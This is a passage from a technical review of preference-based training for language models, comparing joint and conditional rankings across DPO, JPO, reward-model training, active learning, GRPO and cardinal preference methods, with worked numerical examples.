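Bansal and colleagues also tried recombination for a test on AlpacaEval 2.0. They paired chosen responses with rejected responses to other instructions and trained JPO on these pairs without collecting new verdicts. JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points, much less than the 8 points Yin and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. With 805 instructions, a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smaller gain could well be due to chance.

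Annotators often disagree with recombined labels. In the annotation study, they reversed 19% of such pairings and called 28% ties, confirming only about half. Training on these labels could still help, though this may seem odd.

This is because recombination adds no new judgments of individual responses. Suppose the correct fruit list and the beach activities won their conditional rankings. DPO raises the probability of both and lowers the probability of the flawed fruit list and the sunscreen advice. Pairing the correct fruit list with the sunscreen advice, and the beach activities with the flawed fruit list, moves all four probabilities in the same directions as before. Only the size of each change differs, because it now depends on a response to another instruction. The overall effect is much like that of KTO, with winners moving above a common level and losers below it.

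A model also can't learn instruction offsets from recombined labels. These labels imply that every winner beats every loser, however easy or hard the instructions are. This does little harm to a language model, but it would be a serious error in a reward model whose scores have to be comparable across instructions.

New joint labels can also rank two winners or two losers, and they record reversals, which recombination assumes don't happen. It is less clear that a language model gains anything from this extra information. On TL;DR, KTO came within half a point of the JPO run that used as many labels as DPO. If KTO's labels came from splitting conditional rankings, as is usual, KTO got nearly all of the benefit without any joint labels. On Anthropic-Helpful, JPO did clearly better than KTO, but only in the run with twice as many labels as DPO.

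All these models date from 2023. Current models make far fewer of the gross errors that any kind of comparison would catch, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest, but the derivations apply to any language model. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) adapted RPO to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It normalises the weights over each column instead of each row, so they add up to 1 for each rejected image rather than for each preferred one.

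A fair test of new joint labels would involve training two models on the same pairings of chosen and rejected responses, one using the assumed winners and the other using annotators' verdicts, with ties removed from both sets. A third model could train on verdicts about pairs of two chosen or two rejected responses. People would then compare the models' responses. At the rate Bansal and colleagues paid, having two people judge 11,800 comparisons would cost about $4,200. Recombining the old labels costs nothing, so the new ones would have to produce a clear improvement to be worth buying for this purpose.

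## Reward models trained on simulated joint rankings

Reward models score each instruction-response pair directly, so they don't have DPO's problem with joint rankings. Sun and colleagues argue that joint rankings also produce more accurate labels. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two items differ a lot in quality, and responses to different instructions usually differ more than responses to the same one.

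Their experiments also favour joint rankings, but used existing reward models in place of human annotators. This assumes that people would find it no harder to compare responses to different instructions than responses to the same one.

### Why larger gaps should mean fewer errors

Suppose every instruction-response pair has a true score r, and let Δ be the absolute difference between the two scores in a comparison. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better item with probability ξ(Δ), which is at least ½ and rises with Δ. Their main case is ξ(Δ) = σ(kΔ), where k measures the annotator's skill. An annotator with k = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large k almost never makes a mistake.

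Their Proposition 10 is about the size of the gaps. It assumes that a model's responses to each instruction have normally distributed scores, whose mean and variance can differ between instructions. For instructions picked at random,

E|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| ≤ E|r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)|.

The left side is the average gap between two responses to the same instruction, and the right side is the average gap between responses to two different instructions. The right side is larger because it also includes any difference between the instructions' average scores. The result doesn't require normal distributions, because the two sides differ by half the energy distance between the two score distributions, which is never negative.

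A larger average gap doesn't guarantee more accurate labels, because accuracy levels off as it nears 100%. A few enormous gaps could raise the average without adding many correct labels. Theorem 11 therefore makes the same claim about accuracy itself:

E ξ(|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|) ≤ E ξ(|r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)|).

The theorem requires stronger assumptions. The scores for every instruction must follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, though its center and spread can differ between instructions. The function ξ must be smooth, increasing and concave, so that equal increases in the gap add less and less accuracy.

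The proof starts with two instructions whose average scores differ. That difference shifts the distribution of score differences away from zero, which makes large gaps more common and so can only raise accuracy. If the averages are equal but the scores have standard deviations a and b, the score differences in the two kinds of conditional ranking have standard deviations √2·a and √2·b, which average (a + b)/√2. In a joint ranking, the standard deviation is √(a² + b²), which is at least as large. Because ξ is concave, one wide and one narrow gap give no more accuracy than two gaps of the average width. Averaging over all pairs of instructions completes the proof.

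The proof's step for unequal spreads assumes that the difference between two scores follows a distribution of the same shape as a single score does. This is true of the normal distribution but not of most others, so the proof as written doesn't cover every distribution named in the theorem. If all instructions have the same spread, the argument about average scores is enough.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, leaves both results out of its main text. There it argues only that the theory does not require the two responses to share an instruction.

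### How much skill annotators can afford to lose

When scores are normally distributed, label accuracy depends only on v, the squared skill k² times the variance of the difference between the two scores.

| v | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Sun and colleagues list these accuracies beside the product of the squared skill and the variance of a single score. Their own formula gives half the values they print for this product, because the difference between two scores has twice the variance of a single score.

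Suppose conditional rankings have v = 1, and the average scores of different instructions vary as much as the scores of responses to one instruction. The score difference in a joint ranking then has twice the variance. If annotators are equally skilled at both tasks, v rises to 2 and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5%.

But Theorem 11 uses the same ξ for both protocols, and annotators may well be less skilled at joint rankings. In this example, the gain disappears if k² halves, which means skill falls to 1/√2 (about 0.71) of its conditional level. More generally, if a share ρ of the variance in scores lies between instructions, the break-even level is √(1 − ρ).

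Agreement between annotators gives a rough test of whether their skill stays above the break-even level. In this model, agreement rises with v just as accuracy does, so if agreement falls under joint rankings, skill has dropped below break-even. In the annotation study by Bansal and colleagues, agreement between people fell from 69% to 62% on TL;DR and from 70.1% to 68.8% on Anthropic-Helpful. Taken at face value, the TL;DR figures imply that v fell from about 3.7 to 1.6, that label accuracy fell from 77% to 71%, and that skill was only two-thirds of the break-even level. On Anthropic-Helpful, skill was about 93% of that level, and the shortfall could be due to chance.

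These estimates are rough, partly because the study gave half credit for some ties. They also assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If annotators share a bias towards easy instructions, as the exam studies suggest they might, their agreement will hide some of the loss in accuracy.

Still, anyone planning to collect joint rankings could run the same test, since it doesn't require true scores. If two people each judged 1,000 comparisons under each protocol, the difference in agreement would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

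### How much scores vary between instructions

The break-even level also depends on how much scores really differ between instructions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this share in two sets of human helpfulness ratings, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, and in the scores AI systems gave the same responses. The last column applies the formula above.

| Scores | Share of variance between instructions | Break-even skill |
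|---|---|---|
| Equal spread, as in the example | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Human ratings, HelpSteer2 | About 0 | 1.00 |
| Human ratings, HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Human ratings, HelpSteer, corrected for rating noise | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 to 0.82 |
| Six reward models, HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Eighteen AI scorers, HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

If the HelpSteer2 ratings represent people's true scores, joint rankings can't give more accurate labels, and any loss of skill makes them less accurate. On HelpSteer, joint rankings could help somewhat, but less than in the example. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, so it is unclear which difference matters. Raters who judge each response against the demands of its own instruction would produce a small share, because they have already allowed for most of the difference between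 instructions.

The reversals in the study by Bansal and colleagues fit a model in which scores varied 1 to 1.5 times as much between instructions as within them, or a share of 50% to 69%. The lower shares in human ratings make it more likely that random error caused many of these reversals, although the two studies used different instructions.

Differences between instructions account for a much larger share of the variation in AI scorers' scores than in people's. Theorem 11 predicts a larger gain from joint rankings when scores vary more between instructions, so experiments that use a reward model in place of annotators may show a larger gain than human labels would. Some of that variation may also be meaningless, because developers often train reward models on conditional rankings. If such a model then supplies the joint labels, the experiment treats its arbitrary offsets between instructions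 as true differences in quality.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues generated responses with six base models, which were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on responses written by GPT-4. The instructions came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, each of which has about 42,000 training and 2,300 test instructions. Every base model wrote 10 responses to each training instruction and 500 to each test instruction.

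The researchers used existing open reward models, which they call "golden" reward models, to supply the true scores. A simulated annotator compared two random responses to the same instruction for conditional rankings, and two random instruction-response pairs for joint rankings. It picked the higher-scoring response with probability σ(kΔ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the difference between the two scores. The main runs used k = 1 and 40,000 labels. Other runs varied k from 0.5 to 10, and the annotator's error rate fell from 38% to 5% as k increased.

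To limit computation, the researchers used Gemma 2B to turn each instruction-response pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and trained only a small model to predict a score from that list. Each run took less than half an hour on one processor core, so they could complete more than 12,000 runs, including five repeats of each setup.

In a best-of-N test with N = 500, the trained reward model picked one of 500 responses to a test instruction, and the golden reward model scored the response it picked. All these responses answer the same instruction, so learning the instruction offsets doesn't directly improve this result.

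The researchers compared the usual Bradley-Terry training with classifiers, which treat every winner as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. With conditional labels, a response's odds depend on the quality of its one rival. In the fruit and beach example, the beach list beats its rival 88% of the time, while the correct fruit list beats its rival 82% of the time. A classifier would learn to score the beach list higher, although its true score is 1 and the fruit list's is 2. Joint labels avoid this distortion because every item is compared with others from the same pool.

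Joint labels gave better results than conditional labels on both datasets, and Sun and colleagues call the improvement substantial. They report the same pattern on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry training, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Similar and diverse responses

Sun and colleagues then tested whether joint rankings help because their items are more varied. They had the golden reward model rank the 10 responses to each instruction. They kept the two middle responses in the "similar" condition and the best and worst responses in the "diverse" condition.

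When responses were similar, reward models trained on conditional labels often failed to improve on the base model, and those trained on joint labels did much better. When responses were diverse, joint labels helped less but did no evident harm. Across the similar, diverse and random conditions, the benefit of joint labels was strongly correlated with how close together the conditional responses were.

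The accuracy argument explains only part of this pattern. The next table gives the expected accuracy if scores are normally distributed, skill is the same as in the earlier example, scores vary as much within instructions as between them, and the joint rankings draw on the same selected responses. The gap is measured in standard deviations of the scores for one instruction.

| Responses kept for each instruction | Average conditional gap | Conditional accuracy | Joint accuracy |
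|---|---|---|---|
| Middle two of 10 | 0.25 | 54% | 69% |
| Random two | 1.13 | 67% | 73% |
| Best and worst of 10 | 3.08 | 89% | 78% |

With similar responses, conditional labels are barely more accurate than chance, so it makes sense that training on them failed. But with diverse responses, joint labels should be clearly less accurate than conditional ones, since a joint ranking will often compare two of the best responses or two of the worst. Theorem 11 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to responses sampled at random. If joint labels did no harm here, something else must have made up for their lower accuracy.

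Sun and colleagues also found that two random responses were about as close in score as the two middle ones, and they conclude that ordinary annotation lacks variety. But if the scores were normally distributed, random responses should be more than four times as far apart as the middle two. The golden scores may have been far from normally distributed, with most responses to an instruction scoring about the same and a few scoring very differently. A modern project can sample from several models or ask for different kinds of answer, which would make conditional rankings easier without asking anyone to compare across instructions.

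### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers used the same formula and the same k for both protocols, so the simulated annotator was equally skilled under each. The experiments therefore show what happens if the central assumption of Theorem 11 holds, but they don't test whether it does. The researchers also didn't simulate topic preferences, fatigue from reading, or the difficulty of comparing responses to different instructions, such as a good refusal and a good recipe.

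The experiments also did not account for labeling cost, since they used the same number of labels for both protocols. If a joint ranking took 50% longer than a conditional one because of the extra reading, the budget for 40,000 conditional labels would pay for about 26,700 joint ones.

The golden reward model both supplied the labels and judged the result, as GPT-3.5 did in the JPO tests, so a trained model could score well by copying the judge's quirks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a study of how to choose comparisons for labelling, also tests whether reward models pick good responses, but uses two separate reward models as judges. Each judge scored responses chosen from eight candidates on 1,000 new prompts, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. A similar test of joint labels would show whether their advantage holds with a different judge.

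No one appears to have trained reward models on people's joint rankings and compared them with models trained on the same number of conditional rankings.

### Accurate labels and informative labels

A correct label can be nearly useless for training a reward model. If one response is excellent and the other is gibberish, everyone will pick the excellent one, and a model that already scores it much higher will learn almost nothing from the label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, a standard statistical quantity, to measure how much a model can learn from a comparison.

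They start with a simple reward model that describes each instruction-response pair by a list of features, Φ, and computes its score as a weighted sum of those features. The Fisher information about the weights is the matrix

𝓘 = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ,

where dᵢ is the difference between the feature lists of the two items in comparison i, and pᵢ is the chance that the first item wins. With many labels, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights. More information therefore means smaller errors.

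A comparison is most informative when the items have very different features but the outcome is uncertain. The term dᵢdᵢᵀ grows with the difference in features, while pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. With just one feature, whose weight is 1, the two terms work against each other:

| Difference in the feature | Label accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|
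| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

Accuracy and information rise together until accuracy reaches about 92%. Beyond that, the labels become more accurate but less informative. Shen and colleagues compare such cases to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about how good either player is.

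Sun and colleagues give a similar warning in the earlier paper. They prove that a reward model's predicted score differences approach the true ones as the model receives more labels. But their error bound has a term like p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it becomes very loose when one item is almost certain to win. They therefore recommend comparing items that are relatively close in score. This advice fits poorly with Theorem 11, which favours joint rankings because their items are further apart.

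With several features, it also matters what the label is informative about. Suppose again that joint rankings double the variance of the score difference. The extra variation may come from the same features that separate good and bad responses to one instruction, such as clarity and completeness, or from the instruction itself, such as an easy topic, which the response can't change. The table below covers both cases for the example in which conditional labels are 67.5% accurate. It shows the amount of information about the weights that determine which response to an instruction is better, relative to conditional rankings, which are set to 1.

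| Protocol | Source of the extra variation | Skill | Label accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | None | 1 | 67.5% | 1.00 |
| Joint | Response features | 1 | 72.5% | 1.39 |
| Joint | Instruction | 1 | 72.5% | 0.98 |
| Joint | Response features | 0.71 | 67.5% | 1.00 |
| Joint | Instruction | 0.71 | 67.5% | 0.61 |

When the extra variation comes from response features, joint labels are 39% more informative than conditional labels at equal skill. When it comes from the instruction, joint labels are as accurate as in the first case but slightly less informative than conditional labels. Their extra accuracy only helps the model learn which instructions have high-scoring responses. At the break-even level of skill, joint labels are as accurate as conditional ones but contain 39% less information about responses. These figures assume the effect of the instruction is already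 known. If the model has to learn that effect too, the 0.98 falls to about 0.90.

So we can't tell from label accuracy alone which protocol is better for training. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, joint labels improved choices among responses to the same instruction, which suggests that much of the extra variation came from response features. Using golden scores from a single model may also have helped, because one model is likely to reward the same features across instructions.

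### Choosing which comparisons to label

Shen and colleagues used the Fisher information to choose which comparisons to label, an approach known as active learning. In each round of their experiments, they took 500 instructions with 10 responses each. That allows 22,500 conditional comparisons and about 12.5 million joint ones (the paper gives 25 million, which counts each comparison in both orders). They drew 20,000 candidates at random, selected between 125 and 1,000 of them, had a golden reward model label those, and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

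They compared eight ways of selecting comparisons, including choosing at random. Four of them show the main differences:

- Entropy sampling chooses comparisons whose outcome the current reward model finds hardest to predict.
- Maximum difference chooses items whose predicted scores are furthest apart.
- The design-matrix method chooses items with varied features and ignores the predicted outcome.
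- D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it takes both features and predicted outcomes into account.

Maximising the determinant shrinks the overall region of uncertainty around the weights. The formula assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, which isn't true of a neural network. The researchers therefore treat the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features, since the score is a weighted sum of those outputs. Checking every possible set of comparisons would take too long, so they estimate how much each comparison contributes to the determinant of the whole candidate set and keep those that contribute most.

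The tests used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on the Helpful and Harmless data. The researchers measured each reward model's best-of-500 result and how well it ordered 500 responses to a test instruction. D-optimal design and a version of it that also counts the information in earlier labels produced better reward models than the other methods from the same number of labels, and their results varied less. Both versions improved further with small batches and frequent retraining.

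The researchers then repeated the tests with joint rankings, which made learning more efficient in most cases with every selection method. D-optimal design remained the best, but entropy sampling improved the most.

The result for entropy sampling is hard to explain by label accuracy. This method selects comparisons with a predicted outcome close to 50%, so its labels should be among the least accurate under either protocol. Fisher information explains the result better. Two responses to the same instruction with nearly equal scores may also be nearly identical in text, in which case the label provides little information. But responses to different instructions can have equal scores and very different features, so even a noisy label provides some information about how much those features are worth.

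This also suggests a way to save annotators' time. Since most random joint rankings may be awkward or pointless to judge, a project could select the few that connect features the conditional rankings leave unconnected, and use conditional rankings for the rest. However, the formula doesn't account for how hard people find each comparison. It may favour comparing a recipe with a refusal because their features are so different, although annotators would struggle to judge that comparison consistently. The selection method would also need an estimate of how well people judge each kind of comparison.

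### Whether rewards transfer between instructions

Joint rankings help with choices among responses only if what a model learns from one instruction applies to another. Shen and colleagues question this in their appendix. Changing one word of an instruction without changing its meaning should leave the same responses good, so comparisons between the two versions make sense. But rewards might change so abruptly between instructions that a score learned on some would be of little use on others. The researchers hope that instructions vary in a fairly small number of ways and that rewards change smoothly along them, in which case joint rankings could help a model learn how rewards change.

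Rewards probably change more abruptly between requests to a general assistant than between posts to be summarised. "How do I make bread?" and "How do I make sarin?" differ by one word, but a polite refusal is a bad response to the first and a good response to the second. A model that learned from joint rankings to give refusals high rewards in general would do worse on requests for bread recipes, even if all its training labels were correct.

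## Choosing among responses and scoring across instructions

Some uses of feedback compare scores only between responses to the same instruction, so instruction offsets don't affect them. Others compare scores across instructions, where a wrong offset can change the outcome.

### Comparing responses to one instruction

Best-of-N and DPO need only the order of responses to the same instruction. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model could distort the true scores in any way that preserves this order and still pick the same best response.

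Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now widely used to train language models. The model writes a group of n responses to an instruction, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Responses above the average become more probable and those below it less probable. If the instruction has an offset c, then

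(rᵢ + c) − (1/n) Σⱼ (rⱼ + c) = rᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ.

The offset is in both the score and the average, so subtracting the average cancels it. Unlike best-of-N, GRPO uses the gaps between scores, but its original version divides the differences from the average by the group's standard deviation, which removes the overall size of those gaps. With two responses, the results are always +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

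*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives an example of an offset that GRPO ignores. The researchers scored the same response under two versions of an instruction that differed only in whether they indicated a white or a Black person. Responses written for the white version scored 0.331 higher under that version, and responses written for the Black version also scored 0.153 higher under the white version. The average, 0.242, is a constant preference for the white version, and it cancels in GRPO. Each gap differs from this average by 0.089, which is a bonus for responses scored under the version they were written for. This bonus doesn't cancel, so GRPO would reward the model for tailoring its answers to the user's race.

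A judge can be good at telling which instructions have good responses and still be bad at choosing among responses to the same instruction. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 instructions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within instructions. Picking the response with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between instructions (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference scores), which inflated the overall correlation. A judge's accuracy on joint rankings could mislead in the same way, so anyone choosing a judge for best-of-N should test it on conditional rankings.

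### Filtering training data

A developer with a large pool of responses may want to train only on those that score above some threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on this task, using 378 HelpSteer instructions with four human-rated responses each. For each model, they kept the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

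The researchers then generated twelve more responses to each instruction and subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original four. This preserved the order within each instruction but changed the offsets, and the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33. The original offsets must therefore have contained useful information, even for the three reward models trained on conditional rankings, although such rankings don't determine the offsets.

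Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, also found a pattern in the offsets. They had five language models answer 4,000 instructions 32 times each, then used a simple linear model to predict the average score from the instruction alone. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores, and 19% to 34% among maths instructions. The researchers speculate that reward models may learn to use one scale for all instructions because they train on many instructions with only a few responses each.

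Useful offsets are thus a side effect of training, and they may not carry over to new data. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be because the HelpSteer2 responses are better.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with two versions of the loss. The first penalised errors in each instruction's average rating, and the second penalised only errors in the differences between responses to the same instruction. In the larger of these models, the second version ordered responses within an instruction slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, but the responses it kept in the filtering test had ratings 0.12 points lower. The best reward model for best-of-N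 may therefore not be the best for filtering.

The benefit of better filtering to the final model is less clear. A preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on differently filtered data. A single threshold also favours instructions that are easy to answer well, so it changes both the quality of the training data and its mix of topics.

### Deciding when to refuse or escalate

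An assistant could also use a score to decide whether to show a response, refuse, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability that the response is correct, and that such decisions need a calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. But a calibration step that uses only the score applies the same conversion to every instruction, so it can't correct wrong offsets. With the reward model that favoured white users, the same response could pass the threshold for one user and fail it for another.

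Joint rankings could correct the offsets, but they leave one shared constant undetermined, so someone would still have to decide what level is acceptable. A filter that keeps the top 30% doesn't have this problem.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used labels that do provide such a level. The researchers had a language model infer how satisfied users were with 186,000 responses from real conversations, based on the users' later messages. It rated satisfaction on four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the level. On a mixed set of 948 responses, they measured how often a response that satisfied its user outscored one that did not, which amounts to accuracy on joint rankings. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on conditional rankings.

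However, the test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same process as its training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to filter HelpSteer, the responses it kept averaged 3.24, within the range of the other models.

User satisfaction is also a questionable standard for refusals, because users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints. Without this correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, so its scores would have favoured harmful answers even though they were comparable across instructions.

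### Reinforcement learning on a mixed batch

Some reinforcement learning methods compare each response's score with the average across a batch of different instructions. *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends this partly to avoid overfitting to particular instructions. It can also help when there is no group of responses to the same input. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), several models work on a problem in turn, so the later ones see different inputs even when the original problem is the same. The paper therefore uses REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO.

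The table uses the fruit and beach responses again, with an offset of 3 added to both beach scores. It shows each score minus the relevant average, before any division by a standard deviation.

| Response | Minus group average, before and after | Minus batch average, before | Minus batch average, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fruit list | 0.75 | 1.38 | −0.13 |
| Flawed fruit list | −0.75 | −0.13 | −1.63 |
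| Beach activities | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.88 |
| Sunscreen advice | −1.00 | −1.63 | −0.13 |

With the batch average, the offset makes training slightly discourage the correct fruit list, which it had previously encouraged the most. The offset doesn't affect training with group averages.

Over many samples, an offset shared by all responses to an instruction does not favour any of them. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing them all up equally has no net effect. But a real batch has only a few responses to each instruction, so the offset adds noise. Large differences between instructions' offsets also increase the batch's standard deviation, which shrinks the useful part of every update. This kind of training can therefore work without comparable scores, but it is more efficient with them.

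### Trade-offs between instructions

Even a method that only compares responses to the same instruction has to make trade-offs between instructions, because a change to a language model may improve its answers to some and worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that rankings can't show which of these changes are worthwhile, because they record which response is better but not by how much.

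Their impossibility result concerns conditional rankings. Suppose model A gives the better response to one instruction and model B gives the better response to another. Two developers agree on which response is better in each case, but they disagree about which instruction matters more, so one prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. Any algorithm that uses only their conditional rankings, which are identical, must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the wrong model however much data the algorithm has.

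Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected these amounts from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The annotators didn't pay anything, and the researchers rescaled each person's answers to make them comparable. The annotators reported that giving amounts took only 6% to 10% longer than ordinary rankings. In one example, they valued a list of data structures 6.34 higher than a response that contained only a spreadsheet error. In another, they valued a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" only 0.13 higher than the alternative.

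To use these amounts, the researchers developed Cardinal DPO (CDPO), which trains a language model so that the difference between two responses' DPO scores matches the amount. They compared it with DPO in three experiments:

- **Choosing between two models:** The models differed on only three instructions, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 tests, and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 tests where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.
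- **Simulated labels:** A reward model supplied the size of each improvement and later judged the trained models. CDPO reached a 50% higher average score than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.
- **Human labels:** CDPO and DPO favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each comparison by the amount annotators would pay, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, CDPO won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%.

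The experiment with two models is the most convincing because it directly measured people's preferences between models. But the same people gave both the amounts and the overall preferences, and ordinary rankings already led to the right choice in five of six tests. The simulated labels had no human error, so they show what accurate sizes could achieve rather than what people can provide. On Arena-Hard, the 2.1-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 if the test used the benchmark's usual 500 instructions.

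### Whether joint rankings meet the objection

The impossibility proof doesn't cover joint rankings, but Whitfill and Slocum also prove that adding an offset to all scores for one instruction never changes which model is better. Both models have to answer that instruction, so both totals change equally. The offsets that joint rankings reveal are therefore irrelevant to the choice of model. That choice depends on how large the improvements are, whereas a joint ranking compares levels of quality.

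Suppose one instruction asks for a short history of a company and another asks for a cover letter. Model A gives the right founding date but writes a clumsy letter. Model B gets the date wrong but writes a polished letter. Annotators rank all four responses, and these are two sets of values that fit their ranking:

| Response | Model | If the date matters more | If the style matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
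| History with the right date | A | 10 | 10 |
| Polished letter | B | 6 | 9 |
| History with the wrong date | B | 5 | 8 |
| Clumsy letter | A | 4 | 2 |
| Total for model A | | 14 | 12 |
| Total for model B | | 11 | 17 |

All six comparisons between the responses have the same result in both columns, but model A is better in one column and model B in the other. So even a complete, error-free set of joint rankings would not be enough to choose between the models.

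In some cases, though, joint rankings are enough to tell which model has the higher total. If each model wins on one instruction, there are six possible orders of the four responses. In two of them, one model's better response beats the other's better response and its worse response beats the other's worse response, so its total must be higher. For example, suppose one model gives correct medical advice and writes a clumsy letter, while the other gives dangerous advice and writes a polished letter. If the correct advice ranks first, followed by the polished letter, the clumsy letter, and the dangerous advice, then the first model is better overall. We couldn't tell this from conditional rankings alone.

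The share of annotators who prefer each response provides more information than the order of the responses. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over another equals the difference between their scores. In the column where the date matters more, 99.3% of annotators would prefer the right date and 88% would prefer the polished letter, which gives score improvements of 5 and 2. Conditional rankings would be enough to calculate these improvements, without joint rankings.

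But this requires annotators' verdicts to be equally noisy on every instruction. If people are less consistent about company histories than about letters, an improvement to a history will look too small. Joint rankings could help here. Write H and H′ for the histories with the right and wrong dates, L and L′ for the polished and clumsy letters, and ℓ(a, b) for the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer a to b. If every comparison between a history and a letter has the same noise level s, then

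ℓ(H, L) − ℓ(H′, L) = (H − H′)/s and ℓ(H, L′) − ℓ(H, L) = (L − L′)/s.

Both improvements are now in the same unit, so we can compare them.

This method also needs enough verdicts to estimate the odds, which is hard when the gap is large. About one annotator in 150 picks the worse response when the gap is 5, and about one in 22,000 when it is 10. Comparisons with responses of intermediate quality, including responses to other instructions, could divide a large gap into smaller ones that are easier to measure.

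A more basic problem is that a difference can be easy to notice without being important. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two improvements the same size. Choice probabilities measure the size of an improvement only if annotators make more mistakes when less is at stake.

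The researchers also object that the amounts people would pay don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in annotators' judgements, not for the sizes of improvements across a dataset. Their own simulated experiment suggests that reward models can learn useful sizes from rankings, because the reward model that supplied the sizes came from the Skywork series, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list as trained on pairwise preferences.

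It would be more direct to show annotators two improvements, such as the corrected date and the polished letter, and ask which matters more. This would settle a trade-off between two instructions, but not whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones. For that, annotators have to say how much each improvement matters or compare groups of improvements.

The training method must also preserve the sizes of the reward differences. If GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, a trivial improvement can have as much influence as a vital one, even if the reward model measured both correctly. Subtracting the group average and then dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would remove the offsets between instructions while keeping the relative sizes of the differences.

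### Ratings and rubrics

Ratings also give scores that can be compared across instructions, but only if raters use the scale consistently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a reliability of 0.71 for the average of three people's ratings on the HelpSteer2 validation set, where 1 would mean no random error. This implies only about 0.45 for a single rater. Ratings also don't necessarily measure how much better one response is than another because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, the steps on a rating scale need not be equally large. Going from 1 to 2 may matter much more than going from 4 to 5.

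Language models can rate responses cheaply, but they often give different responses the same rating. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could choose any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. In a test on 7,000 pairs of responses, its ratings tied on 60% of the pairs. When it compared the responses directly, only 4% tied, and it achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 21% for ratings. The test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, which raised both results. When the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always picked a winner by direct comparison, and was right 78.5% of the time.

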